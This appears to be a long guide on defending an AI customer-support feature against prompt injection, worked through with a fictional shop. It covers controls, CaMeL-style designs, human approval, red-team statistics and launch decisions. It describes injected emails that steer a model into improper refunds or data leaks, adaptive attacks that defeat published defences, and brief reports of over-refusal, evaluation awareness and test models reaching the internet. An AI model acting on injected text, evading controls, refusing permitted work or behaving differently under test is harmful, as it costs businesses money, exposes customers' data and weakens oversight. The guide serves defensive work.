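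A reviewer should therefore test what a setting does instead of trusting its name. With the setting off, the reviewer should list the tools that the model can still call, use each one to request an address on a test server, and check that server's log. The strongest version of the control is a network firewall that lets the feature connect only to a short list of addresses. The invented shop's assistant doesn't need to browse, but it can send data out by email, so the shop's code could send replies as plain text, delete links to other companies' sites, and refuse any recipient except the address on the customer's account.

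### Caps, memory, secrets and suppliers

Six more controls belong in the review. Most are cheap to check, and several address harm that needs no attacker.

| Control | What it stops | Evidence to ask for | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for code that the model writes | Hostile code that changes live systems or contacts outsiders | A test program that tries both and fails | The sandbox contains live credentials or has open internet access |
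| Spending and rate caps | A fooled or looping model that repeats an action thousands of times | A test that reaches the limit per customer and the limit per day | The cap applies to each action and not to the total |
| Rules for writing to memory | Hostile instructions that survive into later sessions | The list of fields the feature may save, with the origin and expiry date of each entry | The model writes free-text notes and later treats them as fact |
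| Secrets kept out of prompts | An attacker who talks the model into revealing a password or key | An automated search of system prompts and tool descriptions | A developer pastes in a key while testing and forgets it |
| Vetting of third-party tools and connectors | Outside software that brings in hostile text or excess access | An owner, a fixed version and a permission list for each tool | The supplier changes the tool after approval |
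| The provider's data terms | A provider that keeps customers' text, or trains on it, beyond what the company promised them | The contract and account settings now in force, with their dates | Terms or default settings change after launch |

Caps help the invented shop most. Suppose its code allows one refund per order and $1,000 in refunds per day, after which staff must release the rest. The worst day would then cost $1,000 instead of $250,000. An attacker could still use up the allowance and delay honest customers' refunds, so the shop needs someone to work through the queue. The shop can limit the assistant's memory just as strictly. If the assistant can save only a preferred language and a delivery slot, each chosen from a list, it cannot store a note claiming that the customer is entitled to refunds.

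Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that code in a sandbox, sealed off from other systems, can still leak data through the answer it produces. They also recommend giving an agent narrow tools, such as a file search that cannot run programs on the files it finds, instead of general commands.

To vet a connector, the team has to run it and watch what it accesses, as well as read its description. Many agents discover tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. Yan (2026) observes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority verifies that an MCP tool's name and description fully cover what it does.

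Data terms belong in the review because an AI feature sends customers' words to another company, though the terms do not prevent prompt injection. The terms also change, so a company that reviewed Atlassian's Rovo in 2025 would have to check them again. Atlassian set 17 August 2026 as the date for changes to how it uses customers' metadata and in-app data to improve its products, and gave administrators settings to control this use.

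### Six design patterns

The controls so far limit what a fooled model can do. A team can also arrange the system so that hostile text never reaches the part that makes decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for doing this, each of which gives up some of the agent's flexibility:

- **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A support bot might send a link to the last order or point to the password page, and do nothing else.
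- **Plan-then-execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the task is to email today's calendar to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can alter the message but cannot add a second recipient.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model call reads each document alone and returns something tightly constrained, such as yes or no, which the system then combines. A hostile invoice can misclassify itself and no other.
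- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model handles the results as named placeholders, and ordinary code fills in the contents.
- **Code-then-execute.** The model writes a complete program for the task, which may call tools and quarantined models. The system then runs it on the untrusted data.
- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's message once it has turned it into, say, a database query, so the wording cannot influence the reply.

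Planning first protects against third parties but not against the person who makes the request. In the invented shop the email is both the request and the untrusted content, which is why the patterns for a support chatbot suit it better. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation for that case. The shop could combine them with a quarantined reader:

1. A model without tools reads the email and returns an order number and one request type from a list of twelve.
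2. Code checks that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, applies the returns policy and the caps, and pays or declines.
3. A second model call writes the reply from the request type, the decision and the policy. It never sees the email, or the delivery instructions that customers can write.
4. Code sends the reply to the address on the account.

An attacker who controls the reader completely can now choose a wrong request type or order number, and the code checks both. They can still falsely claim that a kettle is broken, but people could do that before the shop had an assistant. The design is less flexible, because an email that fits none of the twelve types goes to a person, and replies will sometimes miss a detail that the customer cared about.

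### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a record of where every piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works using the example of a request to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message.

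1. The privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing untrusted, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the program calls the quarantined model, which reads the channel and returns a value in the form of an email address.
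4. The interpreter stores that value with tags, called capabilities, that record its sources and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits them.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as code examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

A hostile message in the channel can change the address that comes back, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the program already exists and the model that wrote it never receives the message. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. Keeping the outgoing message from going to the wrong address requires a policy, such as one that blocks recipients taken from untrusted text.

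*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how much protection comes from fixing the plan first and how much from the policies. It sorts the 144 pairings of task and attack in the banking section of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office work. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that the honest plan would never include, so fixing the plan first was generally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, such as a payment, so protection depended on the policies.

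CaMeL's guarantee does not cover whether the quarantined model's answers are true, so a hostile document can still produce a false summary. Data can also determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that some tasks take their instructions from the untrusted data itself. "Deal with the next email" is one such task. The invented shop could use CaMeL only if its plan covered every kind of email in advance, which would come close to the twelve-type design above.

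CaMeL completes far fewer tasks with its protections in place, though estimates differ. In tests by Garby and colleagues, it completed 18 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate without them, and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version let through none of 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Both sets of tests come from teams presenting rival systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's creators, tested it without policies on a set of industrial tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Newer models seem to recover part of the loss by planning better, but they still cannot complete tasks that the policies forbid.

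Later work has also found weaknesses in CaMeL. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never tags the marker as depending on the secret balance. A later step can then send an email if the marker is still "rich", which reveals that the balance is high. They built a language with a machine-checked proof that such leaks cannot occur, except where a program explicitly declares untrusted data trustworthy.

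Attacks can also succeed when agents hand work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The summary included an attacker's instruction from the database, and a coordinating agent pasted it into a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The fix is to pass instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. This stopped every attack in their tests, but task completion on the industrial set fell by about three more points.

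CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before it runs. It maps every possible path through the program and searches for one that breaks a rule. At the invented shop, a rule could forbid any path that reaches a refund without first checking the order. If the search finds such a path, the model is shown the path and can repair the plan before any money moves.

### When human approval works

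Teams often require a person to approve any action they cannot make safe in code. Approval can stop harm that nobody wrote a rule for, but only if the person understands the request, and ordinary approval prompts seldom help them understand it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send an innocently named file that it had filled with raw invoice rows. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Approval fell to 32.5% when the screen showed the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log, and to 24.2% when it also stated the combined consequence, such as that the attachment came from raw rows.

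Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the consequence may have added to it, but the range of plausible effects included zero. Reviewers also took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because an employee who sees one attack in a thousand requests has less reason to stay alert.

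Frequent permission requests wear people down. In a survey of 16 users reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a team shouldn't read a high approval rate as a sign of trust.

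In a study by Yan, people who set rules in advance blocked a smaller share of an AI agent's unrequested actions than people who judged every action individually, by 20 percentage points. The 113 participants, who had no software background, went through a simulated day in which the agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had requested. The rule-setting group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. The study involved no attacker, but a person approving an injected action would see the same approval screen.

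*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, which is to approve a whole plan once. This reduces interruptions but works only if the agent cannot depart from the plan afterwards, as in CaMeL.

Approval is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo. The approval prompt should draw on records kept by code, because a fooled model's account of its own action can't be trusted, and the approval should lapse if any detail of the action changes. The invented shop could have code settle routine refunds and send staff only the unusual ones, such as a second claim from the same customer within a month. Fifty such cases a day, at 33 seconds each, would take staff under half an hour. The caps should still apply to refunds that a person has approved, because a quarter of unsafe requests got through even on the best screen that Hossain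 and colleagues tested.

### What filters and model training are good for

Filters and training are the most disputed controls. Their defenders can point out that a team can put a filter in front of an existing product without redesigning it, and that providers train their models to resist injection before any customer uses them. They can also point to good results. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 planted attacks against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, none succeeded, compared with 36% against the older GPT-4.1.

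Critics reply that a real attacker, unlike a fixed set of attacks, can see a failure and rephrase. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attack can be worded in endless ways. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because of how it was worded. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves caution against taking the zero as proof of immunity, citing large-scale tests in which people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model.

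A little arithmetic shows why both camps can be right. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks, and an attacker sends the invented shop 100 differently worded emails. If each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker can send 100 emails with almost no effort. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, a filter that blocks nearly all casual attacks may barely slow a patient attacker.

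Filters also stop legitimate work. If the shop's filter wrongly flagged 1% of 5,000 emails a day, 50 honest customers would wait for a person each day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that making a filter harder to fool tends to increase such errors. Training can also make a model refuse legitimate work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent tests, possibly because the set-up resembled an attack.

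A team can reasonably rely on a filter to remove common, unsophisticated attacks and to warn that someone is trying. It can rely on training to make each attempt less likely to work, which matters most for harms that code cannot detect. For example, no cap or permission check can detect a reply that gives a customer false advice, but a model trained to resist attacks is less likely to write one. Neither filters nor training can set an upper limit on the damage. To check whether a design depends on them too heavily, the reviewer can assume both have failed and work out what an attacker could then take. In the redesigned shop, the refund caps limit that to $1,000 a day.

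## Testing the feature with attacks before launch

In red teaming, people or programs try to misuse the finished feature before real attackers can. This shows whether the limits set in the design review hold, and how often an attacker gets far enough to need stopping. Security teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.

The test has to cover the whole feature, including its model. Providers test their models, and some test their own products, but only the shop in our example can test its system prompt, order records, refund code and outgoing mail. EchoLeak depended on a chat window that fetched images automatically, and testing the model alone would not have exposed that.

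### From the map to a test plan

For each action and data store on the map, the tester works out what an attacker would gain and writes down that goal as an event someone can check for. The table lists these goals for the redesigned assistant at the fictional shop.

| Attacker's goal | Where hostile text could enter | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| A refund that is not due | Email, attachment | The payment record shows a refund that the returns policy forbids |
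| Another customer's order details | Email, delivery instructions | A distinctive word from one dummy customer's order turns up in mail to another |
| A message to an outsider | Email, delivery instructions | The mail server logs a recipient who is not the account holder |
| Influence on a later session | Email, saved preferences | A session a week later ends differently from one with clean records |
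| A false promise | Email, attachment | The reply offers terms that the policy does not contain |
| A large bill | Long emails, attachments | The model costs for one sender pass a set amount |

Each goal needs a test through every channel an attacker might use to reach it. In the redesign, delivery instructions should never reach the model that writes replies, and the shop can check this by planting hostile text in them. With six goals, four channels, five differently worded attacks for each combination and ten tries per attack, the shop would make up to 1,200 runs, which a program can do unattended.

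The tester should also record how far each attack got. Suppose 300 attacks on the refund process get the model to make 40 improper requests, and the code that checks orders rejects them all. The attack success rate is zero, but the shop has learned that it depends on that code to prevent improper payments, and that a bug there would be expensive.

These tests should run on a copy of the feature that has the same code, settings and permissions as the live one but uses a dummy payment service and cannot reach live systems. That isolation is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models under test had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

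### The US government's hijacking tests

A fixed list of attacks can reveal very little, as the US government showed in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The staff used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office work. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

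The staff then joined testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated workplace and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so the result would not depend on tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the chat program Slack. A real attacker may therefore need to know very little about the feature.

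Both tests used the same model. A team that stopped after the 11% result would have reported that the agent was fairly resistant, and attackers could have proved the team wrong with only some effort.

CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed later without any change. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one try per task and 80% with 25.

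The average hid large differences between the tasks. The mildest task was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks seldom got the agent to steal data, but one success would do far more damage than many stray emails. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was easy and would also do severe damage. The invented shop should likewise report each goal separately. If attacks produce false promises 10% of the time and leaks of customer data 0.5% of the time, a single average would hide how often each one happens.

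### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The hijacking tests covered one model with no special protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined whether 12 published defences do better against attackers who adapt. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. Their developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with attacks that predated the defence or general attack programs that nobody had adapted to it.

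Nasr and colleagues used programs that repeatedly propose an attack, observe how close it came to succeeding and revise it. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed against over 90% of the attacks. The table gives the results for prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95%, against as little as 1% for the benchmark's fixed attacks |
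| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three of them, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the check, 95% with it |

A product team should take into account how much help these attackers had. They had large computing budgets, and when they attacked a filter, their program received the filter's confidence score after each try. Someone who emails the invented shop sees only its replies. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all and did not measure how much work it would take. All 12 defences also rely on a model behaving well or on recognising an attack. None uses ordinary code to limit what the model can reach, so the results do not apply to the controls in the redesigned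 shop.

Even so, the study implies that testers should know how the defences work, see the filter's decisions and have time to revise their attacks. An attack that succeeds only with inside knowledge still counts, because attackers can gain that knowledge through trial and error or from a leak, and the MELON result shows that they may not need it. Failing to break the feature is evidence that it is secure only to the extent that the testers tried hard. As Nasr and colleagues point out, no test of this kind can prove that a defence is sound.

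### What software finds and what people find

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the people, since hundreds of them pooled their successes against one program. Even so, a team relying on software alone would have missed about three in ten of the attacks that somebody could find.

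Software can run far more attacks than people can. It can try the same attack 200 times, translate it into 20 languages, send it through every channel and repeat all of this after the next change to the system prompt. But people notice problems that no one thought to program the software to test for. For example, a member of the invented shop's support staff might see that the assistant treats a replacement and a refund for the same kettle as separate requests and grants both. A search for better attack wordings would never have found this flaw, because it involves no hostile instruction.

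The shop therefore needs at least two kinds of tester: someone with security experience who did not build the feature, and someone who knows how customers cheat. If it can afford an outside specialist, that person's time is best spent testing the attack goals that would cost the shop the most, with full access to the design.

Few companies can recruit as many attackers as the competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. Success rates differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones, but seldom the other way round. A team borrowing attacks should therefore look for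 ones that succeeded against highly resistant models.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the invented shop makes 300 independent tries at obtaining an improper refund and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Statisticians look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

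If none of 300 attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, all 300 attempts would fail less than one time in twenty. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. A single success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A rate of 1% sounds low until hostile emails start to arrive. At 20 a day, the calculation used earlier for a filter puts the chance of at least one success at

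1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% in a day

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8% in a month of 30 days

The shop should expect about six successful attacks that month. The next table repeats the calculation for tests of different sizes, assuming the true success rate is the highest rate consistent with a clean result.

| Tries without a success | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one success in a day | In a month |
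|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 45% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 6% |

Even after 30,000 tries without a successful attack, the chance of one succeeding in any given month could still be 6%. When the shop could not tolerate a harm even once, it needs a limit in code, because more testing of the model would not make the feature safe enough at a reasonable cost.

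### Why real attempts break the arithmetic

The calculation wrongly assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. These two errors bias the result in different directions.

Success tends to cluster because some situations are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible. The formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one success. If CAISI's 57% had applied equally and independently to every try, 25 tries would have succeeded practically every time, but the actual success rate was 80%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a similar result for another model, Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 2.68% of its tries and at least once in 27 of the scenarios. If every try had independently had a 2.68% chance of success, the attacker would have had a 99.6% chance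 of succeeding at least once in any given scenario, and an 84% chance of doing so in all 40.

For the shop, this means that 20 copies of one hostile email are closer to one try than to 20. The shop might well get through the month without a successful attack. But if the email works, most of the copies will probably work too, so the losses would come in a burst. A daily cap on refunds helps more against a burst than a low average success rate does.

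The upper bound errs the other way and makes the shop overconfident. Suppose its 300 tries were 30 attacks repeated ten times each. If the repeats added no information, the shop would in effect have made only 30 tries, and the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, and varying the wording, the channel and the customer's history brings it closer to 1%.

Attackers can also change an email that fails, and an attack that works can spread to other people, so a fixed percentage doesn't capture how the success rate rises over time. The most serious problem is that the bound covers only the kinds of attack the team tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of an automatic safety check in its programming tool, Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported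 a success rate of 0.00%. Treating all 720 runs as independent puts the upper bound at 0.4%, and counting only the 72 scenarios puts it at about 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then wrote an attack for that particular set-up, which neither bound covered because it was not in the test, and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

### The latest figures from providers

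A team choosing a model will find published attack success rates, and the newest are impressive as well as alarming.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 37 scenarios with known attacks from public competitions | 0.1% chance of success in one try, 1.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 40 coding scenarios, automated attacker, 200 tries each | 2.68% of tries, 27 of 40 scenarios |
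| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | The same scenarios, with a stronger automated attacker | 90.93% of tries, all 40 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own test of indirect injection | 97.13% resisted |

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the 97.13% figure in October 2026, along with 99.99% for direct injection. If 97.13% of attacks failed, 2.87% succeeded. That this is close to the 2.68% for Opus 5 is a coincidence, because the companies used different tasks and different attackers. The two rows for Opus 5 show how much the attacker matters, since the rate rose from under 3% to over 90% when the security firm Gray Swan trained its attacking program for longer and on more varied attacks. Syed and colleagues found that results are hard to compare throughout the research on agents, because studies differ in their tasks, their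 assumptions about the attacker and their ways of reporting.

Whether the success rate counts tries or scenarios matters just as much. Against the stronger attacker, adding Anthropic's detector for injected instructions cut the rate for Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of tries. But with or without the detector, at least one of 200 tries succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. A company should look at the rate by scenario if attackers can easily try many times, and at the rate by try if they get only one chance.

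A reported attack success rate can also partly reflect a different model from the one in the heading. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends some cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the filter had sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Even that result doesn't reliably show how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks, because the filter may have removed the most dangerous requests first.

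Results vary by task too. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, every attack failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic says its adaptive coding and screen tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try again without fear of detection. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it means the high figures don't predict what will happen to a customer any better than the low ones do.

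Comparisons between models are more reliable when one tester runs the same attacks on all of them. Gray Swan did this with the benchmark of known attacks, where an attack succeeded within 15 tries 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, the best had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. A gap that wide probably reflects a real difference, though Anthropic published the comparison and notes that other companies' models may have had extra safeguards switched on. A model with a low attack success rate may also do worse on a harder test. PromptArmor, the firm that tested Rovo, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of business tasks is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

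These figures can help the invented shop shortlist a model, but they can't replace its own tests, and they go out of date quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that by November Anthropic had published a card for Fable 5.2, also with a section on prompt injection. The shop should therefore look up the figures for the exact version it plans to run.

### How a test can mislead

Old attack lists are free and easy to run, but a good score may show only that the provider has already trained its model against them. Published sets can also leave out the strongest attacks on purpose. Gray Swan released 95 attacks from its competition that had worked on one open model, and chose them because they had failed on every closed commercial model. A team that rents one of those closed models would very likely pass all 95 and learn nothing. Gray Swan plans to refresh its full benchmark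 every quarter with new competitions, and a quarterly update would also be sensible for a product team's own list.

An empty test account can hide a vulnerability. If the dummy customer has no orders and the database has no other customers, an attack aimed at someone else's address returns nothing, and the tester records a pass. The test copy needs years of plausible orders, some customers who complain repeatedly and a few who share a surname.

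Realistic data may also keep the model from noticing the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. The audit did not concern prompt injection, and nobody has established how large the effect is or whether it makes models look safer. Testers can still avoid obvious giveaways, such as a customer called Test User with an order for "item 1".

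Scoring attacks by whether the model refuses, rather than by whether harm occurs, produces errors in both directions. A model may say it cannot help but still call the refund tool, or it may agree to a request that the code then rejects. Where possible, the scores should come from the payment record, the mail log and the database. Those records don't show whether a reply contained a false promise, so teams often have a second model grade the replies. Nasr and colleagues warn that hostile text can fool these graders too, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. The shop should have a person read every attack reported as successful and a sample of those reported as failed.

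### Harmless tasks alongside the attacks

A feature that refuses everything would pass every attack test. The security company Reco tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with attacks and gave them almost identical safety scores, even though Fable 5 returned an empty answer 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong with the request. These figures cover only responses to attacks, and a test made only of attacks cannot show how either model treats honest customers.

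The remedy is a parallel set of harmless tasks that the feature ought to complete. AgentDojo has this built in: according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a free version that anyone can rerun, it measures how well an agent does its work as well as how well it resists attack. A product team should build its set from the mail it really receives, with the personal details replaced, and add the cases most likely to set off a filter by mistake. For the invented shop, these include:

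- a customer who writes "please ignore my last email, I've found the receipt"
- a customer who forwards a scam message and asks whether the shop sent it
- an angry message in capitals that demands a refund which really is due
- an order whose delivery instructions tell the courier to leave the parcel with a neighbour.

Some test runs should combine an honest request with a planted attack, for example an emailed complaint about an order whose delivery instructions contain hostile text. Ideally, the assistant ignores the attack and resolves the complaint. Blocking the whole email is safe but leaves the customer waiting, and anyone who can plant text could disrupt the service by getting emails blocked.

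The harmless set needs to be large as well. If the shop tries 500 harmless emails and the assistant wrongly blocks five, the estimated error rate is 1%, or 50 customers a day. The 95% range runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the real number could be anywhere from 16 customers a day, which would be a small nuisance, to 116, which would take another member of staff to handle.

A team should run the attack set and the harmless task set on the same version of the product. Otherwise it can tighten the filter to block the attacks, loosen it to allow the harmless tasks, and report two good results that no single version achieved.

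### An automated set to rerun at every change

Test results apply only to the version the team tested. A new sentence in the system prompt, a different model, a reworded tool description or a new document for retrieval can each invalidate them, and none of these looks like a security change to the person making it. Software teams deal with this through regression tests, a fixed set of tests that runs automatically on every change to catch anything that has stopped working.

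For the invented shop, the collection would hold:

1. Forbidden tool calls made directly, without the model, such as a second refund on one order. The code must reject every one, and a single failure means that a control has broken.
2. Every attack that has ever worked against the feature, including any from real incidents, along with variations on each.
3. A sample of attacks for every pairing of goal and channel in the test plan.
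4. The harmless tasks.

Testers need to repeat the attacks and analyze the results statistically, because the model's output varies even when nothing has changed. Suppose the shop has accepted an attack success rate of about 1% for false promises and makes 300 attempts at each change. It should expect three successes, but will often see four or five by chance. If it investigates whenever there are seven or more, it will get false alarms in about 3% of runs. It would detect a real rise to 3% about four times in five, and would catch most of the missed cases on the next run.

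The collection should also run on a schedule, perhaps weekly, because the provider can change something even when the shop's code stays the same. During Gray Swan's tests for Anthropic, a change in the default settings for newer Claude models turned on thinking, in which the model works through a problem before answering, whenever a program didn't set that option. Some runs were therefore wrongly labelled "without thinking", and their results went into earlier system cards before Gray Swan found the mistake. The shop can guard against this by setting every option explicitly and storing the model version and settings with each result.

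Teams tend to adjust a feature until it passes its own tests, so after a few months the attack collection measures little beyond that tuning. The shop can slow this down by hiding some attacks from the developers, as CAISI did when it set tasks aside, and by bringing in people to write new ones every quarter. When the feature gains a new tool or data source, rerunning the old attacks isn't enough because they were written for the earlier system, so the testers have to start again from the attacker's goals.

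## Deciding whether to launch

When testing ends, the team has a list of findings, such as an account that can open too many records, attacks that worked and legitimate emails that the filter blocked. Someone has to decide which of these the team must fix before launch, which it can fix afterwards and which the company will accept.

### Findings that block a launch

A finding should block the launch if a fooled model could do harm that the company cannot tolerate even once and that no code prevents. A broken control should also block the launch if other decisions rely on it. The redesigned shop, for example, can tolerate a model that sometimes requests improper refunds, because code checks every order. If a reviewer calls the refund tool directly and receives a refund for an order that doesn't exist, the check is broken and the shop no longer has a reason to tolerate those requests.

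The team can fix a finding after launch if the harm is small and staff would notice it and could undo it. The launch decision should then include a condition that names the fix, the person responsible, the deadline and what happens if the team misses it. Without a consequence, a deadline is easy to postpone once the product is earning money. The shop could put the consequence in code, so that the assistant stops saving preferences on 1 March unless someone has recorded the fix.

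| Finding at the invented shop | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool pays on an order that does not exist | Blocks launch | A fooled model could pay anyone |
| One customer's session can open another's order | Blocks launch | Nobody can take back a disclosed address |
| The program that reads attachments has a known security flaw | Launch without attachments | Removing the function is quicker than replacing the program |
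| Saved preferences never expire | Fix within 30 days | The assistant can save only a language and a delivery slot |
| 1% of attacks produce a false promise | Launch, with staff reading a daily sample, and decide again in 60 days | The shop can correct or honour most false promises cheaply |
| The filter wrongly holds back 50 emails a day | Accept | Answering them takes staff a few hours |

### Why worst-case loss is the better basis

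Companies often rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of a loss by its size. For prompt injection, the size is much easier to establish than the likelihood. Suppose *p* is the chance, on any given day, that someone finds a hostile email that works and sends it in bulk. In the shop's first design, one $50 refund for each of 5,000 emails would cost $250,000. If staff stop each attack by the end of the day, the expected loss in a year is

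365 × *p* × $250,000

| Chance of a bulk attack on a given day | Expected yearly loss without a daily cap | With a $1,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $9,125 | $37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $91,250 | $365 |
| 1 in 100 | $912,500 | $3,650 |

Without the cap, the decision depends on which row is right, and the shop can't find that out before launch because it can test how often an attack works but not how many people will try one. With the cap, misjudging *p* by a factor of 100 would throw off the shop's estimate of its yearly loss by less than $4,000. The uncapped figures are also too low, because the first design let a single email trigger several refunds.

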